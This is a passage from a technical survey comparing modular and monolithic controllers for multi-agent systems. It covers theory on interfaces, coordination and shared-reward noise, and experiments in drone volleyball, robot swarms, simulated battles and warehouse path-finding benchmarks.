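In the example, the left side is one bit and the right side is zero. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to teams of language models that exchange written messages. It also restates the inequality in terms of errors: the lowest error rate achievable from C is never higher than the lowest from M, because anyone who holds C can compute M and then apply whatever rule the receiver would have used.

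The inequality doesn't show that the loss is large, and adding the expected clearing time to the message would restore the whole bit. The inequality also applies within a monolithic network, because each layer computes its output from the layer before. End-to-end training can adjust those layers to keep whatever raises deliveries, whereas the designer of a fixed message has to foresee what will matter. The loss is also relative to a receiver that could have had all of C. A robot that cannot see the lanes at all is better off receiving "blocked" than receiving nothing.

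A deeper problem is that the argument assumes a receiver able to use everything in C. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information for a receiver limited to some family V of prediction rules:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V is the lowest average prediction loss that any rule in V can reach, without X in the first term and with X in the second. If V contains every possible rule, the difference between the terms equals mutual information. Otherwise, processing X can increase the usable information. An encrypted text and its decrypted version hold the same information in the standard sense, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other. But a program that can process only ordinary language can extract almost nothing from the encrypted version. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) builds on the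 same objection and defines a measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data. A traffic module that turns a million pixels into "clears in 1 step" may therefore help a small route planner more than the pixels would.

Tran and Kiela tested this with a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on questions that require combining four facts. They corrupted part of the text and compared a single agent with a team that works through the question in sequence. The single agent did better when they replaced 30 per cent of the text with random tokens (words or parts of words), but the team did better at 70 per cent. Masking tokens gave the same pattern. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent was still ahead at the heaviest level of each. If the team reads the same corrupted text, its messages cannot contain more information than that text does, so its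 lead must come from using the text better. On clean text with equal token budgets, the single agent usually matched or beat the teams.

### Two agents and two doors

Another argument against dividing control is that agents that choose separately may fail to coordinate, like the two robots facing one free cell. In a simpler version, two agents earn a reward only if they go through different doors. If each picks one of the two doors at random, they succeed half the time, whereas a joint policy that picks randomly between "left, right" and "right, left" always succeeds.

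*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) calls this the XOR game and uses it to test standard methods. If both agents run the same policy and go left with probability α, they succeed with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most one half. VDN does no better. It adds up a separate value for each agent, and the sum that best fits the true rewards is 0.5 for every pair of doors, so neither agent has a reason to prefer either door. As with the free cell, neither VDN nor QMIX can represent the rewards exactly. Fu and colleagues prove that no method can if it requires the agents' individually best choices to make up the team's best choice. Such a method might still act correctly with the wrong values, because it only needs to score one of the two good pairs highest.

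Copying a good joint policy can make performance worse. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) studies separate agents that learn to imitate a central policy by minimising squared error. If the doors are at positions −1 and +1 and an agent can't tell which pair the central policy has chosen, its best prediction under squared error is the average, 0, which is the wall between the doors.

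Lee and colleagues show that one shared random bit solves the problem. One agent goes left on 0 and right on 1, and the other does the opposite. As long as each has its own rule for reading the bit, they always succeed without exchanging a message. More generally, if good joint behaviour is a mixture of K patterns, and the agents can act independently within each pattern, then log₂K bits, rounded up, are enough. A thousand patterns need ten bits, which the agents could store before they start work.

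Fixed roles, in which one agent always goes left and the other always goes right, are simpler still. Fu and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, which makes repeated small adjustments towards higher reward, can find such a solution when the agents have separate policies. Copies of a shared network could also learn roles if an identity tag distinguishes them. Fixed roles preserve only one of the two solutions, so a replacement agent that has learned the same role as its partner will fail every time. Choosing in sequence, the middle way that Amato describes, also solves the problem and preserves both solutions, but it requires the agents to communicate.

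The example is an argument against choosing each robot's move independently, not against modular design. A monolithic network that samples each move separately has the same weakness, while a pipeline with a central route planner doesn't.

### Errors in series

If each step of a job is right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the job, a ten-step job succeeds 0.99^10 = 90.4 per cent of the time. A hundred-step job succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time. For it to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

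Checks between modules can achieve this without improving the modules. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and a check catches nine errors in ten, never rejects a correct result, and sends every rejected step back for another attempt. A step then ends correctly with probability 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.001), or about 99.9 per cent, so a hundred checked steps succeed about as often as ten unchecked ones. The controller makes less than 1 per cent more attempts, although the checks require extra work.

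Where no reliable check exists, a system can repeat the step and take a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) samples answers from a language model until one is k votes ahead. If there are two candidate answers and each sample is correct with probability p, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, the vote selects a wrong answer about once in 43 million steps, so a run of a million steps has roughly a 98 per cent chance of being error-free. Each step takes about ten samples. Like the redundant safeguards in the previous section, the method depends on failures being independent. It also requires the right answer to be the most common one. If the model gives the same wrong answer at a particular step 60 per cent of the time, the correct answer wins that vote only about 4 per cent of the time.

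A monolithic network is also prone to serial errors, because any one of a hundred decisions in a row can ruin a job. Each added module is another place for errors to occur, but its interfaces also give engineers places to catch them. In both designs, many mistakes are less serious than we assume when we multiply success rates. A robot that takes a wrong turn can often turn back, although it cannot undo a collision.

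### Modules that pursue their own scores

A module can also do its own job perfectly and make the whole system worse. Suppose ten robots can reach the packing station by a short aisle or a long one. The short aisle takes 20 steps for a robot alone, and each additional robot adds two steps for every robot in the aisle. The long aisle always takes 26. A planner that minimises distance sends all ten robots through the short aisle, and each takes 38 steps. Sending two through the short aisle and eight through the long one cuts the average to 25.2 steps, even though the robots travel farther in total.

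End-to-end training avoids this conflict in principle. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) lists among the method's merits that every learning step aims at the final goal. In a pipeline, engineers can instead change the planner's measure, for example by penalizing each route for the delay it causes other robots, but they have to notice the problem first.

In joint fine-tuning, engineers train each module on its own measure until it works reasonably well, then train all of them together on deliveries. The separate stage can use intermediate labels, and the joint stage can correct conflicts like the one in the aisles. Joint training can also change what a message means. A field labelled "target position" might come to hold a point beyond the target, because that makes the motor controller drive faster. Glasmachers points out that nothing in end-to-end training forces a module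 to keep the role its designer intended.

### The noise in a shared reward

Training everything on the final outcome also has a drawback, because the shared reward mixes the effects of each robot's moves with the effects of all the others'. Suppose robot three makes a good move just as robot seven gets stuck. Deliveries fall, and the shared reward counts against robot three's move. Adding more robots adds more of this noise to every robot's learning signal.

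Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, use an approximate formula from earlier work for the variance of the signal that tells agent i how to change its policy:

Var(ĝ_i) ≈ σ²_self + (N − 1) · σ²_others.

The first term comes from the agent's own random exploration and the second from the other agents'. In a simple game where N agents distribute demand over N resources and share the penalty for congestion, the measured variance rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. This is an increase of about 640 times when the number of agents grew 300 times, a little faster than the formula predicts. Averaging over more trials reduces the noise, but the number of trials has to grow with the number of agents.

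Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit that holds for any algorithm that learns only from the shared reward. In their example, each of n agents has one right and one wrong action, and the team sees only the fraction of agents that chose correctly. One trial can therefore give only n + 1 different results, which is very little information about n separate choices. In the worst case, finding a nearly optimal policy takes at least

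(0.32n + ln(1/4)) / ln(n + 1)

trials. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights, the formula gives about 2,800 trials, or more than seven years at one trial a day. If each light could see its own reward, a single trial would solve this example, because a light that earned nothing would know to choose the other action.

In more realistic problems with local rewards, Bagnell and Ng show that the number of trials can grow only logarithmically with the number of agents. They assume that each agent directly affects a limited number of known neighbours, and that the exploration policy visits every local situation often enough. But agents that maximise their own local rewards may miss the best result for the team, as the distance-minimising planner does. The method in the proof avoids this by using the local rewards to estimate a model of the whole system and then finding a policy for the team, though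 finding that policy can take a great deal of computation.

Several methods reduce the noise while keeping the team's objective. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves irrelevant agents out of each agent's learning signal and shows that this lowers the variance. Phan, Ritz and colleagues argue in *VAST* that dividing a team value directly among many agents becomes a bottleneck. Their method sums the agents' values within sub-teams, combines the sub-team values, and trains the whole system end to end. It outperformed methods without sub-teams when the teams were large enough.

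Yang and Liu use engineering knowledge to give each agent a second signal during training. In their cloud-computing task, a mathematical model of queues gives an efficient distribution of work across the servers, and the signal indicates whether the agent's action moved the system towards that distribution. In the congestion game, the variance of this signal levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards. The method requires that moving towards the model's recommendation improves the team's result. Once training ends, the agents act without the model.

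All these remedies add structure to the learning signal, and none requires separately built modules. Learning from one shared outcome causes the noise, so a modular controller trained only on deliveries has the same problem as a monolithic network.

### Parts that change together and stall together

In joint training, each part also has to learn while the others are changing. Suppose both agents in the two-door game currently go left. Each learns that going right would have worked, so both switch and fail again. Researchers call this non-stationarity, because an agent's surroundings include other agents whose behaviour keeps changing. Phan and colleagues note that it breaks a standard assumption of reinforcement learning when agents learn independently.

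Updating one agent at a time removes much of the moving-target problem, but the others don't learn in the meantime. Developers of language-model teams sometimes train only the orchestrator and keep the sub-agents frozen. Modules trained separately on fixed data avoid the problem during training, but may receive unfamiliar inputs when engineers connect them.

Glasmachers showed early on that modules can also stop one another from learning. Each module had to copy its input, which marked one of ten options, through a layer of only four units. A single module learned this easily. When Glasmachers connected several in a row and trained them together, the amount of training needed rose about tenfold with each added module. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not solved the task after a billion training corrections. A correction to one module has to pass through all the later ones, and while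 those are untrained, it gives almost no useful information about how the module should change.

The result is mainly of historical interest. Glasmachers called the examples "somewhat contrived", and the modules lacked the shortcut connections that let corrections bypass layers. Engineers now routinely train networks with a hundred or more layers end to end, so the tenfold increase does not hold in general.

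Another experiment shows a problem that better network design would not necessarily remove. A simulated robot had to plan five moves using two modules, one that predicted the results of actions and one that chose them. When the modules were trained together, they succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the others, the robot settled into turning on the spot, which avoided penalties. The action module needed accurate predictions, but the prediction module could learn to make them only if the robot explored. Training the prediction module first, on random actions, solved the task. Both procedures used the same two modules, so the comparison isolates the effect of training them together.

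### Does the Bitter Lesson count against structure?

The broadest argument against designed structure is historical. The essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but that progress then levels off and general methods that can use more computation overtake these systems. Its examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, massive search outperformed programs based on human understanding of the game and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

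On a strict reading, the essay applies here, because Sutton argues against building simple ideas about a list of things, including "multiple agents", into AI systems. An interface that reduces traffic to "blocked" and "free" builds in such an idea, and so does a hand-written rule for assigning orders. If computation keeps getting cheaper, learned replacements should eventually do better.

But the essay does not reject all structure. Sutton accepts that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, much as parameter sharing applies the same weights to every robot. He also credits success in Go to large-scale search and to learning a value function through self-play, and a program that combines them has separate components for exploring moves and evaluating positions. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, also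 takes its target to be expert domain knowledge. On this reading, the lesson counts against dividing labour according to a designer's theory of the task. It has much less force against shared weights, learned sub-teams or separate computers for robots that lack a reliable radio link.

Sutton's argument also depends on computation being the main constraint and becoming more abundant. For the 100,000 traffic lights, the main constraint is the number of days of real traffic available to learn from. More computation helps there only if engineers have a good simulator or a method that learns more from each day. More computation also does little for a search over every joint action. Each additional robot with five moves multiplies the number of joint actions by five, so doubling the computation isn't enough to add even one robot. However, even a central controller can avoid such a search.

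Yang and Liu's results show that the lesson is hard to test over a short period. With ten agents, their guided method scored −9.69 on the cloud task, where higher is better. MAPPO, a standard method without the queueing model, scored −29.40 despite training for 2.5 times as many episodes, so built-in knowledge clearly helped at that budget. With 50 agents, however, heavy guidance sped up early learning, while light guidance reached a slightly better final score (−8.75 compared with −9.04). This matches Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps early and limits progress later, but the difference is small, and even the lightly guided version used the queueing model. A better test would increase the computing budget over a wide range and check whether the hand-built part's advantage shrinks or reverses.

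## Simulation experiments with small teams

Theory does not show which design is better for most real tasks, so researchers also train both kinds of controller in the same simulator and compare the results. A fair comparison gives each design the same amount of training, usually measured in simulated time steps. A controller trained for ten times as long as the other may perform better for that reason alone.

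### Three-a-side drone volleyball

In *VolleyBots*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a simulator in which two teams of three drones hit a ball over a net with rackets. A team has at most three hits to return the ball. Each drone has to stay in the air by adjusting the thrust of its four rotors, reach the ball in time, and play its part in a sequence of pass, set and attack. The second drone lifts the ball for the third to strike.

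The first teams learned by self-play, improving by playing against current or earlier versions of themselves. Every drone ran a copy of the same network, which turned the drone's observations directly into rotor thrusts. After a billion simulated steps, these teams could serve but had not learned more advanced teamwork.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues then trained five skills separately (hover, serve, pass, set and attack) and wrote rules by hand for assigning them. When the opponents hit the ball, the back drone passes, the front-left drone sets, and the front-right drone attacks to the left or right at random. This hierarchy won 69.5 per cent of 1,000 episodes against the strongest self-play team. Over that many episodes, chance in the matches would shift the result by only about three percentage points either way, but another training run might have produced a stronger or weaker team. The hierarchy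 may also have had more training, because the paper does not show that the five skills together took no more than the billion steps used for self-play.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hand-written rules with a learned strategy. Their controller, Hierarchical Co-Self-Play (HCSP), has seven skills at its lower level: serve, receive, pass, set, attack, hover and go to a point. A drone's current skill sets its rotor thrusts 50 times a second. The skill receives the drone's own state and usually the ball's position and speed. In some cases it also receives a short instruction from the upper level, such as "left" or "right" for an attack. It receives no information about the other five drones.

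The upper level is one central network that receives the state of all six drones and the ball. It makes a decision only when a racket hits the ball or the ball crosses the net, so a team's three hits and the crossing that follows require four decisions. At each decision, it chooses one of six options for the passing drone, one of three for the setter and one of four for the attacker. These make 72 combinations, but the network needs just 13 outputs because it scores each drone's options separately.

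Training has three stages. In the first, each skill trains separately on rewards the researchers wrote for it. The serve has eleven reward terms, including terms for the drone's tilt, its distance from the ball and where the ball lands. Skills that follow one another in play also train in that order, which the researchers call policy chaining. The attack skill practises on balls lifted by the already trained set skill, and a hover skill learns to steady the drone straight after the attack.

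In the second stage, the researchers freeze the skills and train the strategy by self-play. Each new strategy plays against a weighted mixture of earlier ones and earns reward when its team wins or touches the ball. Because the strategy acts rarely, most recorded time steps contain no decision to learn from. The researchers keep only the steps with a decision and credit each decision with the reward that arrives before the next decision. Strategies trained this way won 90.5 per cent of matches against strategies trained on ordinary samples.

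The third stage, co-self-play, trains skills and strategy together. A skill no longer earns its hand-written rewards. Its new reward is

r_skill = r_team − c · KL(π_new ‖ π_old),

where r_team is the reward that the strategy receives, π_new is the skill being trained and π_old is a reference version of it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two versions differ in the probabilities they give to each action. The constant c sets the penalty for drifting away from the reference skill. Without any penalty, the win rate against the second-stage team stayed just above zero, because match results come too rarely to guide 50 motor commands a second. With c = 0.01, performance collapsed. A value of 0.0001 produced versions that won more than half their matches.

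In this joint training, the researchers tuned the strategy with only one skill at a time and kept the other skills frozen, because tuning all of them at once gave win rates near zero. They attribute this failure to non-stationarity, the problem of learning while everything else changes. They did not tune the serve and receive skills. When a tuned skill won more than 70 per cent of its matches, they added it to the original skills as an extra option, then trained a new strategy from scratch over the enlarged, frozen set.

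HCSP won an average of 82.9 per cent of its matches against five baselines. It won 71 per cent against the hand-written hierarchy from *VolleyBots*, so its average against the other four, all self-play methods, was about 86 per cent. It also won 71.5 per cent against its second-stage version, which combined a learned strategy with frozen skills.

Again, Zhang and colleagues do not show that the training budgets were equal. They list a billion training steps for each skill. There are eleven skill networks, including five versions of hovering, one for each skill it can follow. At that length, the networks would need 11 billion steps in total before the strategy began to train. The researchers give no budget for the baselines, but the same self-play methods had a billion steps each in the earlier work.

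### Gains from division and gains from joint tuning

The four volleyball comparisons change different things at once.

| Comparison | Win rate | What differed between the sides |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written strategy over learned skills, against self-play | 69.5% | Division, rewards for each skill, hand-written tactics |
| HCSP against four self-play methods | About 86% on average | Division, rewards for each skill, a central strategy, joint tuning |
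| HCSP against the hand-written hierarchy | 71% | A learned strategy, a different set of skills, joint tuning |
| HCSP against its frozen-skill version | 71.5% | Joint tuning, more skills to choose from, extra training |

The 69.5 per cent result is the better guide to the gain from division, because the hierarchy had no joint training. However, the researchers also supplied its tactics and wrote a separate reward for each skill. Another experiment by Xu, Zhang and colleagues indicates how much detailed rewards can help without division. Two drones had to set the ball and strike it into the opposing court. Their score was the average of the success rates for the setter hitting the ball, the attacker hitting it, the ball travelling downwards, and the ball landing in the right place. All methods trained for a billion steps. With MAPPO, which gave both drones the same undivided network, the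 score was 0.25 when the drones were rewarded only for the task itself. The setter hit the ball but did not send it to the attacker. Extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as hitting the ball in the right direction, raised the score to 0.99.

Some of the benefit of separate skills may therefore come from their rewards, as the theory of intermediate labels would suggest. The rewards probably don't explain all of it, since the three-a-side self-play teams also received intermediate rewards and still failed to learn team tactics. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of separating skills more directly, on a single drone that had to attack and then hover. They compared two chained networks, one for each skill, with one network trained on both sets of rewards. Both versions learned to attack about equally well, but only the chained version learned to hover afterwards.

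The comparison within HCSP isolates the effect of joint tuning better, because both sides have the same two levels. But the final controller trained against the second-stage team, so its 71.5 per cent win rate partly reflects learning to beat that particular opponent. Zhang and colleagues also tested both versions against a mixture of controllers drawn from ten independent training runs and weighted to be hard to exploit. The second-stage version won 31.4 per cent of these matches and the final version 47.6 per cent. This gain of 16 points is a better estimate of the general improvement, although longer training and the larger choice of skills may account for part of it.

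Tuning the skills changed how the teams played. Before the third stage, every team used three hits, because the set skill had learned only to lift the ball for an attacker. After joint tuning, the setter sometimes sent the ball straight over the net, as human players do in a "dump" shot, although no one had written a reward for it. The strategy adapted by assigning the would-be attacker to hover. This change supports Glasmachers's warning that end-to-end training can alter what a module does. An engineer who reads "set" in the controller's log can no longer be sure that the drone will set the ball.

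### Where a single network does as well or better

Some experiments favour less division. An early example, *One Policy to Control Them All* (Huang, Mordatch and Pathak, 2020), studies the limbs of simulated walking bodies instead of the members of a team. Each limb runs a copy of one shared network, receives only its own sensor readings, and exchanges messages of 32 numbers with the limbs attached to it. In the most successful version, messages travel from the outer limbs to the torso and back before the body moves. The controller, called Shared Modular Policies, is modular but trained end to end on the body's reward.

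On a single body, the researchers considered a monolithic network "a much easier optimization problem", because limb modules have to learn what messages to send one another as well as how to move. In a comparison with equal training, each design controlled the same walker for a million steps, in four runs. The monolithic network scored 3,593 on average. The modular controller scored 3,215 when messages met at the torso and 3,710 when they met at the left foot. These averages do not show which design performs better, because the modular scores varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 448 and 581). The monolithic network was more consistent, with a standard deviation of 111.

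The modular design had a clear advantage when one controller had to move many different bodies. Huang and colleagues created variants of walkers, hoppers and humanoids by removing limbs, trained on 80 per cent of them and tested on the rest. The modular controller learned to move the training bodies and also worked on the test bodies, which it had never controlled. The monolithic network did poorly on every collection of variants. But to fit all the bodies into one fixed-size network, the researchers filled the unused inputs with zeros, which is a crude solution. The result is evidence against networks with a fixed list of inputs, but a central network can be built without one.

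Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how to avoid it. An ordinary central network joins all the agents' observations into one long list, with separate weights for each place in the list. It grows with the team, and it has to learn separately that robot three's coordinates mean the same kind of thing as robot seven's. In the alternative, a layer computes its output for agent i as

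v(x_i) + tanh(w(x̄)).

Here x_i is agent i's input, x̄ is the average input across the team, and v and w are small one-layer networks that are the same for every agent. Tanh keeps the team term between −1 and 1. If two agents swap observations, they also swap outputs and nothing else changes, a property called permutation equivariance. This property lets the same weights be used for a team of any size, as long as each agent's observation keeps the same length.

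The two kinds of central network, ordinary and equivariant, were compared on a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks. Going from four agents to eight increased the ordinary network from 10,900 weights to 23,720. The equivariant network grew only from 11,650 to 13,190, because each agent had more landmarks to observe, and it earned higher rewards at every team size. Some of the difficulty attributed to central control therefore comes from network designs that ignore the similarity between agents.

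In their main experiments, Xu, Bollig and colleagues took four standard methods with decentralised execution and replaced the decentralised policies with the equivariant central policy. They matched the number of training steps, the settings and the width of the layers, and ran each version five times, which makes this one of the better-controlled comparisons. On the StarCraft tasks, the central versions took between 7 and 22 per cent longer to train on the same hardware. The table gives scores for the best policies trained with QPLEX, which, like QMIX, combines individual values into a team value.

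| Task | Measure | Decentralised execution | Equivariant central policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, tiny map, 4 robots | Reward per episode | 23.2 | 44.6 |
| Warehouse, small map, 4 robots | Reward per episode | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| StarCraft, 6 against 8 | Wins | 0% | 57.5% |
| StarCraft, narrow corridor | Wins | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | Wins | 99.4% | 97.5% |

In the warehouse, a robot earns a reward of 1 for each requested shelf it delivers, so the central policy nearly doubled deliveries on the tiny map. The gains were usually smaller with QMIX. In the six-against-eight battle, for example, its win rate rose from 42.8 to 61.3 per cent. The central policy's advantage disappeared in the largest battle, where the decentralised versions already won almost every time and finished slightly ahead.

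These experiments compare central with decentralised execution. They don't test separately built modules, because neither side was divided by function and both trained on the team's reward. The central policy could also use every agent's observations without penalty. This advantage mattered more in the landmark task, where the researchers had removed teammates' positions from each agent's observations. The ranking might change if the agents communicated over an unreliable radio link. The equivariant design gives identical outputs to two agents with identical observations, so it could not assign them fixed roles in the two-door game. The experiments avoided this problem by including an identity tag in each observation.

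A more recent experiment tests whether one network can handle several sub-tasks in a row. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to fly a two-armed spacecraft towards a tumbling piece of debris, grip it between two flat discs and stop its rotation. Engineers usually build a separate controller for each phase. Such modular controllers tend to accumulate errors at the boundaries between skills, and contact with the target is particularly difficult because the forces on the spacecraft change suddenly. The single policy succeeded in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials, although it was not given the target's mass, which varied threefold.

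The designers still divided the task, but they did so through the training and the limits on the policy's actions. A signal that changes smoothly with distance determines which rewards apply and holds the arms still while the target is far away. Simply adding up the rewards for the different phases produced a policy that learned neither the approach nor the capture cleanly. The 99.5 per cent figure shows that one network can be reliable across three sub-tasks, but not that it would beat separately learned modules with the same training budget.

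### Larger groups and smaller robots

Studies published in 2026 apply some of these ideas to larger groups, although still far from the thousands of agents in path-finding benchmarks. *Scaling Up Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Hierarchical Heterogeneous Modular Architectures* (Geng, 2026) proposes hierarchies to handle more agents and longer tasks. Its proposals include a benchmark for long tasks with several objectives, a three-level controller that combines self-organising neural networks with several reinforcement-learning agents, and a way to use language models as planners without training them on the task. The abstract concludes that such architectures offer "unified, interpretable solutions" to the scaling problem, but it reports no scores or training budgets to compare with those of the experiments above.

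*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) divides the policy into modules because popular swarm robots have between 2 and 192 kilobytes of memory, too little for most neural networks. In the simulated task, between 4 and 36 robots collected pucks and brought them to a base. They learned only which direction to take when another robot came within four centimetres. Each robot had eight sensors, each reporting whether another robot was close on that side.

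A single learner that treats every combination of readings from the eight two-state sensors as a separate state needs 2^8 = 256 states. The modular version uses one small learner per sensor, each with two states, for a total of 16. Each learner recommends one of eight directions, and a fixed procedure called the council turns the recommendations into probabilities and draws a direction from them. The difference in size grows quickly with more detailed sensors. If each sensor also reported which of eight directions the other robot was heading in, the modular version would need 72 states and the single learner about 43 million.

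Both versions learned for twelve simulated hours, but they used different learning rules as well as different states. With the base in the middle of the arena, all methods performed about equally with up to 12 robots, and the full-state learner collected more pucks with 28 or more. With the base near a corner, the modular version did better with few robots and worse with many. With two bases, the modular version did better than random choices but worse than a fixed avoidance rule that involved no learning.

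Crowding probably hurts the modular version because a robot with neighbours on two sides needs a response that depends on both. Eight learners that each receive one reading cannot represent such a combination, even when their recommendations are added up. The sums of functions studied by Boopathy and colleagues have the same limit. The modular version was, however, more robust to a change in the reward. When Shtossel and Kaminka replaced a reward aligned with the swarm's goal with one that counted only the robot's own time, the full-state learner did much worse, while the modular version performed about as well as before. They have no explanation for this yet.

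*SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) trained up to 100 agents a side in a simulated battle on a grid. Every agent runs a copy of one network, which chooses a move or an attack, decides whether to send a message, and picks the recipient. A team of 100 has 9,900 possible pairs of sender and recipient at every step. SCoUT makes choosing a recipient easier by sorting the agents into loose groups every ten steps and making messages within a group more likely.

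To work out which messages help, a critic estimates how well the recipient will do with and without each message. This credit assignment is similar to COMA's. The groups and the critic exist only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations and the messages it receives.

SCoUT won all 20 evaluation episodes at each of four team sizes, from 20 to 100 agents a side. The strongest competing method was ExpoComm, which uses a preset pattern of which agents can communicate. It won about 95 per cent of episodes with 64 or more agents a side but none with 20. Since coordinating 20 agents should not be harder than coordinating 64, ExpoComm's settings may have been poorly suited to small teams, and the comparison at 20 a side may overstate SCoUT's advantage.

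The plan was to train every method for four million steps. CommFormer, another method with learned messages, ran for six days, roughly four times as long as SCoUT, but completed only about half of those steps with 81 agents a side and about a third with 100. It won no episodes at any size, even where it finished training.

The evidence about SCoUT's parts is stronger, because Vora and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained each version for four million steps. They used a pursuit task in which several agents must surround each evader. The table gives the percentage of evaders caught.

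| Version | 20 pursuers | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoUT | 94 | 93 | 89 | 90 | 88 |
| Without credit for single messages | 72 | 18 | 28 | 29 | 58 |
| Without grouping | 57 | 10 | 14 | 37 | 41 |
| ExpoComm | 86 | 58 | 62 | 72 | 69 |

Removing either part reduced performance at every team size, but the loss was largest with 40 pursuers and did not grow steadily with the team. Removing the groups also disabled the part of the critic that depends on them, so the resulting loss may not come from communication alone. With 100 pursuers, SCoUT never caught every evader within the 500 steps allowed.

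SCoUT has no modules for separate jobs, and every agent uses the same network. Most of its structure is in the training, as with the methods that reduce noise in a shared reward. This design coordinated 100 agents in this task, so a large team alone does not require a controller divided by function.

### How far small simulations can settle the question

The volleyball simulator also has a six-a-side game on a larger court. None of the self-play methods learned an effective strategy for it, and the serving drone could not get the ball into the opponents' court. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested their hierarchy only with three drones a side. A separately trained serve would probably still work in the larger game, since it needs no information about teammates, but assigning roles to six drones is harder. The three-a-side results cannot show whether the advantage of dividing the policy would grow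 or shrink with six.

The choice of baselines matters as much as the number of agents. Several of the same researchers worked on the volleyball simulator, the self-play baselines, the hand-written hierarchy and HCSP. Reusing their own work was reasonable for a new task, but no outside group had yet tried to build the best possible undivided controller for it. An obvious candidate would combine an equivariant central network with the rewards used to train the skills. Researchers also adjust the tasks. Vora and colleagues changed the pursuit game from its default of 8 pursuers and 30 evaders to versions with more pursuers than evaders, to test large teams of learning agents. The change suits that purpose, but their scores cannot be compared with results on the standard game.

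Volleyball is unusually easy to divide into skills. Coaches already distinguish serving, passing, setting and attacking, and the rules make each hit a natural moment to change skills. Even so, the original list of skills had none for sending the second hit over the net. In a new kind of warehouse or a disaster area, engineers would first have to identify the skills, and a poor choice could cancel HCSP's advantage.

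The most reliable findings come from changing one thing within a single system, such as the failure of HCSP when all its skills were trained at once and the losses when SCoUT did without credit for individual messages. A win rate between two whole designs is harder to interpret because rewards, information and training time usually change along with the structure. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare separately trained modules, jointly trained modules and a monolithic network on the same rewards for the same number of training steps, with three, six and twelve agents.

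## Path-finding benchmarks with up to 20,000 agents

The experiments with drones, swarms and simulated battles stopped at about 100 agents a side. Path finding for warehouse robots has benchmarks a hundred times larger. Hand-written planners, learned policies and mixtures of the two have all run on the same maps.

The benchmarks use lifelong multi-agent path finding, in which each robot receives a new goal as soon as it reaches its current one. The grid rules are the same as in the ten-robot warehouse, except that two robots also may not swap cells. An outside program supplies the goals, so the controller only routes the robots. Its score is throughput, the number of goals reached per time step.

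*Deploying Ten Thousand Robots* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 10,000 robots on six maps: a warehouse, a parcel-sorting centre, parts of Berlin and Paris, and two maps with obstacles placed at random on 10 or 20 per cent of the cells. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, by the independent researcher Jean Seong Bjorn Choe (October 2026), used the same maps and tasks and reran the main rival methods on one type of computer. The methods differ mainly in how they keep the robots out of one another's way.

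### Rules, windows and guide paths

One of the fastest planners is Priority Inheritance with Backtracking (PIBT), which plans a single step ahead. Each robot has a priority and five options, which are to stay put or move to one of the four neighboring cells. It ranks them by the distance from the resulting cell to its goal. Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a row in a corridor one cell wide, A has the highest priority, and its goal is the cell where C is standing. A claims B's cell. B cannot stay or swap places with A, so it inherits A's priority and claims C's cell, and C claims the empty cell beyond. All three move in the same step. If there is a wall beyond C instead, C has no legal move, so B has none either. The method then backtracks to A, which takes its next best option, which is to wait. The robots can get stuck in the same way on the next step, because PIBT does not plan the sequence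 of moves that would let C out.

In Choe's tests, PIBT needed about 7 milliseconds per step for 10,000 robots. On the warehouse map, it completed 19 goals per step, less than half as many as the best methods did.

A planner can work out longer paths instead, but ruling out every future collision takes too long. Rolling-Horizon Collision Resolution (RHCR) therefore rules out collisions only within a window, such as the next ten steps, has the robots carry out the first five, and then plans again. Its plans are close to optimal when there is plenty of space, but in a crowd it has to branch and replan for one collision after another. Arita and Okumura (2026) found in *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* that RHCR could not keep up with 2,000 robots on a large warehouse map. On a 64-by-64 map with 600 robots, Choe measured 7.82 goals per step for PIBT and 0.89 for RHCR, even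 though RHCR had up to ten seconds for each planning call.

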